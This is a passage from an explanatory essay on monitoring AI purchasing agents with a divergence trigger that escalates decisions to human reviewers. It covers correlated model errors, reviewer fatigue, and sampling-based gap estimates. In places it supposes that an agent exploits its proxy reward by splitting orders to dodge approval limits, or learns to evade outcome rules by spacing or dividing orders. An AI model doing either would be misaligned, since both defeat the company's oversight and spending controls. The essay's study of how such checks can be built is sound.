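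Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, blamed the experiment's method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes what he thought N-version programming required, including strict isolation between teams, written communication through a coordinator, and deliberate differences in training, algorithms and tools. He and his former students called the experiment small and its programming process casual, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

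In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in only 0.07 percent of cases on average, less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had never tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group had tested this with 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected independence.

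The critics were still partly right that the process matters. According to Bishop, voting among three of the NASA programs made failures only about 4 times rarer on average, compared with about 13 times rarer in a later experiment with better-quality programs. He also thinks the missile problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic tends to hide errors and then expose several at once. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another experiment with 20 programs, in which fewer than 12 percent of 61 faults were positively correlated. Only two of the shared faults were hard to detect, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. A vague purchasing policy could mislead buyers and agents in a similar way.

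In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Programs written in different languages also failed together. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs sometimes failed, 81 failed in exactly the same cases.

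Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their members had failed in the same cases. It is easier to catch a failure through disagreement than to prevent it by vote, since only one of two programs has to be right. Bishop calculates that if half of all programs have no faults and the other half all share the same fault, a random pair is safe 75 percent of the time and a random group of three only 50 percent.

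### Two classifiers with one wrong label

The image classifiers that Fridman and colleagues compared also shared many errors. ResNet-50 mislabeled 25.2 percent of photographs and VGG-16 mislabeled 29.0 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 7.3 percent of photographs, but they gave the same wrong label on 10.7 percent.

The published figures also imply that the two networks gave different wrong labels for another 9.5 percent of photographs. Both were therefore wrong on 20.2 percent, nearly three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The disagreement rule still caught the 9.5 percent because the two wrong labels differed. Two wrong answers have far fewer ways to differ when there are four purchasing options instead of a thousand labels.

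### Errors that language models share

Both policies would probably be language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

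It has continued with stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and an error correlation of ρ, then

probability that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

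When there are only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong must give the same one, so a disagreement trigger misses the error. The table applies the formula to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report. Frontier models are the most capable models, and the open-weight models here are much smaller ones that anyone can download.

| First and second judge | Error rates | Error correlation | First judge's errors caught by disagreement | Cases sent to review |
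|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical independent judges | 8%, 8% | 0 | 92% | 15% |
| Two of GPT, Claude and Grok | 8%, 8% | 0.56 | 40% | 6% |
| Frontier models from different companies | 11%, 11% | 0.42 | 52% | 11% |
| Frontier model and open-weight model | 11%, 34% | 0.07 | 57% | 35% |

When the two policies share errors, the proportion of errors that divergence catches falls from 92 to 40 percent, even though neither policy is less accurate. Divergence is still a useful trigger for review, since reviewing the same share of cases at random, 6 percent, would catch only 6 percent of the errors.

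Two models can also be confident in the same error, which matters for a trigger based on probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model both got wrong, so the sample is small, but the models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. Each model also gave its wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly. An imitation policy that erred this consistently would give the wrong action a probability far above 5 percent.

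Some of the measured correlation between models' errors may not come from the models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, but the paper notes that mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. But forecasters are also all missing the same information about the future, so a surprising event makes them all wrong together.

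Other results are more encouraging. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that a model gets wrong in the same way in all of 16 attempts. Comparing a model's answers with each other doesn't catch these errors, and larger models don't make fewer of them. But of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6 percent. The questions were open-ended, which leaves more ways to be wrong than multiple choice does. The figure also understates the overlap that matters here, because a 3-nat trigger could miss an error by Qwen if Llama gave the same answer in just one attempt in twenty.

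Adding more models can help if a single dissent is enough to trigger review. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3 against 90.5 percent). Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. Triggering review on any dissent would therefore catch nearly all of the errors, but it would also escalate many correct answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimous and marked wrong on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and two of those were grading mistakes. In each of the other four cases, all the models went wrong for the same reason.

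All these studies compare models that answer questions, and none measures the errors of a model trained to predict people. Their setup is similar to the trigger's, but an agent and its imitation policy could share more or fewer errors than these models do.

### Training a second imitator

An obvious remedy is to compute the gap against an imitation policy that had no part in the agent's training. Let h be the imitation policy that the agent started from and h₂ a separately trained one. For an agent at the KL-regularized optimum, the gap measured against h₂ is

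gap₂(a) = (Q(a) − V) / β + ln [h(a) / h₂(a)]

The second term is large when the agent's starting model makes a mistake that the new one doesn't. Suppose h₂ sends only 0.1 percent of renewals to the wrong supplier and otherwise matches h. In the original example with β = 1, the gap for a misdirected renewal rises from −1.18 to about 4.5 nats, so the renewal is sent to a person for review. But harmless differences between the two imitators, such as a preferred wording, also add to the gap and cause false alarms.

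The new imitator has to differ in ways that change which errors it makes. Hossain and colleagues found that a judge that differed from an existing one only in its random training seed added the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges. Choosing a judge from another company also made little difference, since the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

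A much weaker model's errors are more independent, but partly because it makes so many. In the last row of the table above, pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one catches slightly more errors than pairing two frontier models (57 against 52 percent), but the reviewer sees three times as many cases. Low error correlation is therefore a poor reason to choose an imitator unless the imitator is also highly accurate.

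A company could measure how different two models are before choosing one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the answers that pairs of models gave to open-ended questions to measure how much structure the texts shared. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, where 0 is chance. That reduction is useful, but about half of the excess agreement remained.

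### Changing the records or the inputs

A second imitation policy will not help with order splitting if it learns from the same buyers. The company could instead train one on records that auditors have checked. If the auditors find and remove nine in ten of the split orders, the new policy gives splitting a probability of about 2.4 percent, and the gap for the agent that splits 99 percent of orders rises from 1.60 to 3.7 nats. This requires auditors who recognise split orders as wrong. Using records from a company with better habits would avoid that requirement, but the gap would then also flag harmless differences between the two companies.

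Adding an input helps only if the people whose decisions were recorded used it. If the buyers never read the delivery notes, their decisions don't depend on the overcharges recorded there, and an accurate imitation policy will learn to ignore the notes too. The company then needs a separate check on the notes. Bishop describes a similar practice in safety engineering, where nuclear plants combine protections that work in different ways, such as shutdown rods, boronated water and concrete containment.

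### Reviewing agreed decisions at random

A company can also have people check a random sample of the decisions that the trigger lets through. This can reveal any shared blind spot that the reviewers can recognise, whatever its cause. In the reworked example, a single random check has a 99 percent chance of finding a split order.

Rare faults take much longer to find. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that n random checks all miss it is 0.999^n. To find it with 95 percent probability, this has to be at most 0.05, so

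n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 checks

This assumes that the reviewer always recognises the fault. A reviewer who recognises it half the time needs 5,990 checks, and one who recognises it a tenth of the time needs 29,956.

At 5 per review, 2,995 checks cost about 15,000. If the fault costs 1,000 each time it occurs, the average loss is 1 per decision, so reviewing every decision would cost five times what it saved. Checking a sample is still worth the 15,000 if the agent would otherwise make more than about 15,000 further decisions with the fault, because the company can correct it once a check reveals it.

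It's better to do the checks early. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. If reviewers check 1 percent of them, 2,995 checks take about 300 days, during which the fault occurs about 300 times and costs about 300,000. If they check 10 percent, the same number of checks takes about 30 days, and the fault costs about 30,000. The company can then check a smaller share of decisions until it retrains the agent or changes its inputs.

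Random checks alone are inadequate for catastrophic faults. Finding a fault that occurs once in a million decisions takes about 3 million checks, and its first occurrence might be the disaster. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make the related argument that experiments can't establish that the versions in an N-version program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

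The reviewers may share the policies' blind spot. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They think this makes sense because people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Similarly, a reviewer who always split orders as a buyer may well approve a split. The sample should therefore go to someone with a different job and more information, such as an internal auditor who can see the delivery notes and call the supplier.

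### Rules on outcomes

A rule based on outcomes doesn't depend on either policy. To catch order splitting, the company could total its purchases from each supplier in each product family over the past 45 days, the window used in the Colombian procurement study. It would then hold any order that takes the total above the approval limit. If the limit is $10,000 and the agent splits a $45,000 purchase into five orders of $9,000, the company would hold the second order because it brings the total to $18,000. This would happen even if human buyers split orders every week.

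Other rules could compare each invoice with the contract price, or check suppliers against the sanctions list before every payment. Each would catch a case that the gap between the policies misses, but someone has to anticipate the harm first, which the trigger was meant to make unnecessary. Random reviews can reveal some of these harms, and each fault that reviewers find could become the basis for a new rule.

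An agent may also learn to get around a rule if its training penalizes it for being stopped. It could wait 46 days between orders, or divide them among several suppliers. The company should keep some outcome measures out of training and use them only to check the agent's work. For example, it could compare total spending and the share of purchases that went through approval with the figures from before it deployed the agent.

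## What happens when the agent decides better than the people it imitates?

Besides missing bad decisions that people would also have made, the trigger can hold up an excellent decision because people would hardly ever make it. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, in which the AI system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. That figure came from AlphaGo's model of human play. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. About 100 moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

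A probability of 1 in 10,000 is a surprise of 9.2 nats. A 3-nat trigger would have held the move for review if AlphaGo gave it a probability above 0.2 percent. A reviewer who shared the commentators' first impression would have rejected it, so this false alarm could have done far more harm than wasting the reviewer's time.

Lee won the fourth game with the help of move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A model of human play predicts what players usually do, and the best players' best decisions can be as unusual as a machine's.

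### Why better agents cause worse alarms

When an agent departs from human behaviour, it has made either a mistake or an improvement. Training removes the mistakes and adds improvements. In the invented figures below, the agent makes 1,000 decisions at each stage of training, and 50 of them diverge from human behaviour by more than the threshold for review.

| Agent | Alarms | Mistakes among them | Improvements among them | Share of alarms that are correct |
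|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Experienced | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Expert | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |

The reviewer does the same amount of work in every row but finds far fewer mistakes in the last one.

These false alarms also delay the agent's most valuable decisions. A KL-regularized agent's gap grows with advantage, so a large gap means a large improvement if the proxy reward is accurate. With β = 1 and a 3-nat threshold, a decision worth 2 more than the soft value goes ahead, but the volume rebate from the earlier example, worth 5.82 more, has to wait for review.

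### How far strong play is from human play

Chess is a good place to measure the difference, because computers outplay everyone and websites store huge numbers of human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compares Stockfish and Leela, two engines built to win, with Maia, a family of models trained to predict the moves of players at different ratings. The table shows how often each model matched the human's move in the rating group where it matched most often, and how often it agreed with the Maia model trained to predict players rated 1900.

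| Model | Matched the human's move | Agreed with Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 28% |
| Leela, middle version | 37.1% | 45% |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 63% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 46% |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | – |

Even the strongest version of Leela differed from the human player more than half the time. But Leela's play became more like people's as it improved, because its earliest versions played almost at random. Greater skill therefore doesn't necessarily produce more disagreement, though it does change what the disagreement means.

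Stockfish and the strongest Leela agreed in only 47 percent of positions, about as often as Stockfish agreed with Maia 1900. Many positions have several good moves, so a lot of disagreement reflects neither error nor superior skill. These figures compare only first choices. A 3-nat trigger would fire less often, because it fires only on moves to which the human model gives less than 5 percent probability.

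Later models predict human moves somewhat better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1 percent of human moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. Some of the remaining difference is stylistic. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia chooses captures and checks more often than Leela does.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that every model matched people more often when one move was much better than the rest, because such a move is often obvious, like recapturing a piece. The harmful false alarms should therefore occur mostly on good moves that are hard to see. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) also suggests this, since its classifier became slightly more likely to label a move brilliant when the researchers lowered Maia's estimate of the chance of winning after that move.

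### Ideas that people can check

A reviewer can check an idea without being able to invent it. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent that searches for new algorithms, found a novel way to multiply matrices, which Hassabis describes as a "Move 37 moment". A reviewer can check such a method by expanding it algebraically and comparing the result with the standard formula. A computer can do this in moments for matrices of a fixed size, however strange the method looks.

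A formal proof is similar, because a program can check each step. The reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, but this is usually much easier than finding the proof.

Scientific hypotheses take longer to check. Hassabis also describes an AI "co-scientist" that arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance which researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing in experiments. Someone who received the hypothesis without those experiments could have judged it on little besides its plausibility.

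Business and medical decisions are even harder to judge than Go moves. If the purchasing agent switches supplier and the new one delivers late, the company can't observe whether the old one would have been late too. A patient may recover after a poor treatment or fail to recover after a good one, so one patient's outcome is weak evidence about the choice. The reviewer also has to decide before any outcome is known. This was true in Go as well, since nobody at the board could wait 100 moves to see whether a move was good.

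### What reviewers do with an alarm

Reviewers can approve too readily or reject whatever looks odd, and both errors become more likely when the agent makes better decisions than they do. In Go, the top player Shin Jinseo recently won two games out of three against the program KataGo, but he was given a two-stone handicap, as Lantz describes in *go lives*. If a player that strong needs a handicap, an ordinary professional who overruled KataGo on instinct would usually make its play worse.

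Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39 percent of the plans the same agent proposes.

Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline with repetition suggests that people would miss real problems when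 reviewing a trigger whose alarms are mostly false.

At that catch rate, reviewing the expert agent in the first table would cost more than it saves. Fifty reviews at 5 each cost 250, but if a mistake costs 1,000, reviewers who catch 13.6 percent of mistakes prevent an average loss of only 136. The same reviewers would save 5,440 with the new agent.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action.

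Careless approvals can also distort the trigger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a company uses reviewers' verdicts to adjust its threshold, each careless approval counts as a false alarm, and the threshold rises when it shouldn't.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* predicts that better AI can make overreliance worse, because people have less reason to stay attentive.

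But this doesn't happen everywhere. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that showing admissions staff at a selective college a more favourable algorithmic score barely changed an applicant's chances of admission. In a field experiment at a European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* found that bankers didn't inefficiently override AI investment advice, as some had feared they would. Both groups were making decisions as part of their ordinary work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to finish something else. A company would probably do better to give escalated cases to people whose job is to review them.

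### What a review screen should show

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that escalating a decision to a person is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to judge it. A good approval screen can supply some of the context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into a file several steps earlier and now asked to send that file to the approved auditor.

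| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the benefit came from giving people more information. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it did 7.9 points better than the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For a split order, a screen that spells out the consequence would show all five orders together and their total.

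The trigger can also show what a person would probably have done, which most alarms can't. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of comparison with 628 people who had to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One group saw reasons for the AI's choice, and another saw how that choice differed from the one a model of human behaviour predicted. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI, but when they later worked on new cases without it, the second group got 47 percent right and the first got 39 percent.

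People learned something from the comparison, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps them catch an agent's unusual mistakes. Whenever the AI was wrong, its suggestion was a typical human error, and the alternative on the screen was wrong too. When a reviewer faces a split order, however, the human-like alternative is the sensible one.

Asking the agent for reasons can help if the reviewer can test them. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment on loans. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's main reasons chose better cases in which to overrule it, especially where its reasons seemed inconsistent. They didn't overrule it much more often, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

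Fluent reasons are less useful. Mirsky and colleagues warn that they can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without revealing what it was based on. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. The purchasing agent should therefore attach the supplier's quote and the budget records so that the reviewer can check them. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's proposal also reduces over-reliance, though Buçinca and colleagues note that people tend to dislike it.

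A more structured approach is to find the one point that decides a disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models with different answers to an expert-level question to look for this point together. Either model could change its answer. A weaker model then judged the result and was right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate in which each model had to defend its first answer.

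In the purchasing example, a second model could argue for the human-like choice against the agent. If the agent split an order because the goods were going to four sites, the two models might agree that the right choice depends on whether each site has its own budget. The reviewer would then have one record to check. However, the judges in the experiment weren't people, and the method assumes that both models reason honestly, which is doubtful for an agent that has learned to exploit its reward. Checking facts also can't settle every disagreement, because some are about priorities, such as whether a lower price is worth a longer delivery time.

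### A brake or a checkpoint?

Escalation can slow useful innovation because it lets small improvements through but holds large ones for review by people who didn't think of them. If reviewers reject whatever they don't understand, the agent can beat human performance only by small steps.

But the company can't exempt decisions from review just because they score well, since the split order scored as well as the harmless rebate. A person should review the decisions with a large gap, because those are where the agent's claimed advantage over people is largest and where an error in the proxy could do the most damage.

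Escalating a decision to a human is therefore easiest to justify when the reviewer can check whether the decision is right, as with a new way to multiply matrices, and hardest to justify in a game like Go, where the reviewer has only an opinion. Purchasing decisions fall in between. The reviewer can often make them easier to judge by approving a small version first, such as one minor order from a new supplier before the company signs a long contract.

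The trigger may also stop fewer of the agent's better decisions as people learn from them. Google DeepMind notes that players of all levels have studied moves 37 and 78 ever since the match. If buyers learn about the rebate from the agent and start claiming it, an imitation policy trained on their newer records will give claiming it a higher probability. Once that probability reaches 5 percent, a 3-nat trigger can no longer stop the agent from claiming the rebate.

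### Imitating better people

A company could avoid some false alarms by training the model to imitate its best buyers instead of all of them. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 claims the rebate, but one in five of the best buyers does. The surprise of claiming it falls from 6.91 to 1.61 nats, so the claim no longer needs review. Order splitting still needs review if the best buyers avoid it. The choice of whom to imitate also matters in chess, where the Maia models for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose different moves in 35 percent of positions.

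Imitating past games is not enough to predict the best chess players' moves, because these players calculate as well as recognise patterns. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most human, then trained a small model to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. The improvement was especially large where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw that the human avoided. In such positions, a pure imitation policy would underrate the better move, so an agent that chose it could trigger an unnecessary review.

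Another possibility is to give the imagined human more time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes a player's remaining time as an input. Its accuracy in predicting moves was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.92 points higher when the player was nearly out of time. A trigger could use such a model to predict what an unhurried person would do. However, the study tested only how well the model predicts real moves, so it doesn't show that the unhurried prediction is a better decision.

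These changes would help with decisions that some people already make, or would make if they had time to think, but they would help less with truly new ones. A confident AlphaGo could have played move 37 without review only if the imitation policy had assigned the move 500 times the probability it did.

Records of decisions at the highest skill level are also scarce and may not come from humans. Known computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76 to 98 percent of the data for ratings above 3000 before Carlson removed them. A company whose best buyers already follow the agent's advice would have a similar problem, because it would be comparing the agent partly with itself.

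The company also has to decide who its best buyers are. Suppose it has 1,000 buyers who each place the same number of orders, and one of them splits every order. If the company ranks buyers by the proxy reward and imitates the top ten, that buyer will be among them. A tenth of the training records will then be split orders, so a split order will have a surprise of only 2.30 nats and the 3-nat trigger will never stop one.

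## How could the trigger be built for today's language-model agents?

Once a company has decided which buyers to imitate, it needs a model that predicts their decisions and a way to compare those predictions with the actions of an agent that writes text and operates software. Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, but hardly anyone has combined them.

### Which model stands in for the person?

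The easiest model of human choices to obtain is the pretrained model, the language model before anyone tuned it for a job. But it predicts text in general and may never have seen the company's ordering software. If it hasn't, its probabilities for the four purchasing options are a poor guide to what a person would choose.

Another candidate is a version of the model tuned on human demonstrations, in this case situations from the company's files paired with what the buyer did. Developers often have such a model already, because the reference policy in a KL penalty is often the model after tuning on demonstrations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If another AI system wrote the demonstrations, however, the tuned model imitates that system.

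*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models tuned on demonstrations lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained to the same skill by reinforcement learning. A model tuned on routine purchases might therefore predict those well but no longer predict what people do about a sanctions notice.

The third candidate is a separate model that predicts human actions, as Maia does in chess. It takes in the facts of the case and outputs a probability for each option. This avoids the problem of wording, and the model's errors should overlap less with the agent's. But it can use only the facts someone has encoded for it, so a supplier's apologetic email would probably not affect its prediction.

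A tuned model, preferably built on a different base model from the agent's, seems the best default for most companies. The separate model suits frequent, standardized decisions with plenty of records.

None of the three is the human distribution itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, needed that distribution to measure how far models drift from human language, but couldn't get it. They averaged over three tuned models instead, reasoning that three models were very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. Language models share many errors, so a company shouldn't rely too heavily on that assumption.

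### Why token probabilities mislead

Language models output probabilities for tokens, and it is tempting to add up the log-ratios over the tokens of a message and call the total the gap. For a particular wording w of an action a, that total is

gap(w) = gap(a) + ln [π(w | a) / h(w | a)]

The second term compares how the two policies phrase the same action. Suppose the agent always renews a contract with the same sentence, while the imitation policy renews 60 percent of the time and spreads those renewals evenly over 50 wordings. The gap for renewing is 0.51 nats. The wording adds ln 50, or 3.91, so the total is 4.42 and a routine renewal goes to a reviewer. Averaged over the agent's wordings, the second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so phrasing cannot lower the average total.

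Longer outputs make this worse, because a difference of 0.01 nats per token is negligible in a short command but adds up to 10 nats in an email of 1,000 tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, even the base model's own successful runs accumulated a log-ratio of about 26 nats.

Hidden reasoning causes the opposite error. Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose it ends with "five orders of $9,000 will each go through without approval". Given that sentence, both models would predict a split order with near certainty, and the gap would be close to zero. The quantity the trigger needs is an average over all the reasoning z that a policy might have written, in the form Sullivan and Koller use for answers:

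π(a | s) = Σ π(z | s) × π(a | s, z)

Nobody can add up every possible line of reasoning, but a system can sample some.

### Counting actions instead

A workable procedure compares how often the two policies propose the same thing.

1. Save the situation as the agent received it, including documents and tool results, but leave out the agent's reasoning.
2. Run the agent n more times from that point, with fresh reasoning each time. Record what it proposes without carrying it out.
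3. Draw m proposals from the imitation policy in the same way.
4. Convert every proposal to a fixed form, such as type of action, supplier, total value and number of orders. Put proposals with matching forms in one group.
5. Count how many proposals from each policy, k_π and k_h, fall in the same group as the action awaiting a decision.
6. Estimate the gap, and escalate if it exceeds the threshold:

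gap ≈ ln [(k_π + ½) / (n + 1)] − ln [(k_h + ½) / (m + 1)]

The added halves keep the logarithm finite when a count is zero. If the agent splits the order in 7 of 20 runs and the imitation policy does so in none of 200, the estimate is 4.97 nats and the case goes to a reviewer. Zhu and colleagues drew 16 actions from each of two policies in the same situation to compare their quality, so the sampling is practical.

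I expect step 4 to cause most of the trouble in a real company's system, because a form that is too coarse groups split orders with ordinary ones, while one that is too fine makes every action unique.

In the split-order example, the agent's next command is a single $9,000 order, which looks like any other small purchase. It stands out only if the proposals being compared cover the whole $45,000 requirement, so both models should propose a plan for meeting it, not just the next command.

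The number of samples needed depends on how rare the action is. Seeing a one-in-1,000 action at least once with 95 percent probability takes 2,995 samples, by the same arithmetic as for random audits. But the trigger only has to establish that the imitation policy's probability is low enough to put the gap above 3 nats, rather than measure the probability itself. The table shows how many samples without a match establish this with 95 percent confidence, if the agent's probability is known.

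| Agent's probability | Imitation probability at a gap of 3 nats | Samples needed without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 0.338 | 1.7% | 177 |
| 0.10 | 0.50% | 601 |
| 0.024 | 0.12% | 2,506 |

Routine decisions need far fewer samples. If at least three of the first five samples are renewals, the system can let a renewal through, because a result like that would occur only about once in 860 times if the true probability of renewal were 5 percent.

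Grouping also makes surprise usable as a trigger, since the objection was that any exact wording is improbable. A company could escalate whenever none of 59 human-like proposals matches the agent's. Generating 59 proposals per command would still take a lot of computing for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands, so such an agent might check only commands with lasting effects.

### How far does training move a model?

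Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning changes most of a language model's choices very little. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on problems with checkable answers. More than 83 percent of token positions hardly changed under a method with no KL penalty, and more than 98 percent under a more conservative method. On average, the changes were largest at the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end.

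Where training did change the model, it mostly raised the probability of options that were already plausible. With the no-penalty method, only about 5 percent of the new top choices at those positions had a base probability below 1 percent. If actions behave like tokens, the trigger could miss harmful actions, because training that raises the probability of one from 10 to 95 percent produces a gap of only 2.25 nats.

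Changing a few tokens can still determine whether a model answers correctly. When Meng and colleagues restored the base model's choices at about 5 percent of positions, the conservatively trained model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from about 25 percent to 8 percent. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, so a reviewer shown only the divergent token would often learn nothing from it.

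How far training moves a model depends on the method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO, a common method that scores several answers to the same question against each other, stayed close to the base model at most positions, while another method diverged at far more positions. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trained models that reuse the same layers, the KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run and reached only 0.003 in a run that barely moved.

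Greater divergence doesn't reliably mean better or worse decisions. *TurnOPD* (2026) measured the divergence between a student agent and its teacher at each turn. Failed runs diverged more in a search task, but successful runs often diverged more in a simulated household.

More troubling, when Zhu and colleagues compared single steps taken in the same situation, the trained agent chose better than its base model in only 46.8 percent of coding cases and 42.8 percent of cases in a grid puzzle. In these tests, at least, its departures from the base model were not mostly brilliant moves. After a deliberately inserted error, it did better than the base model in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. Its higher overall success came largely from recovering well, which doesn't help when the step was an irreversible payment.

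All of these studies measure distance from a base model or a teacher, so they describe close relatives of the gap.

### When training drops the KL penalty

Developers disagree about the penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a small penalty left first-try accuracy about the same but made it much less likely that at least one of 128 tries would succeed. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this.

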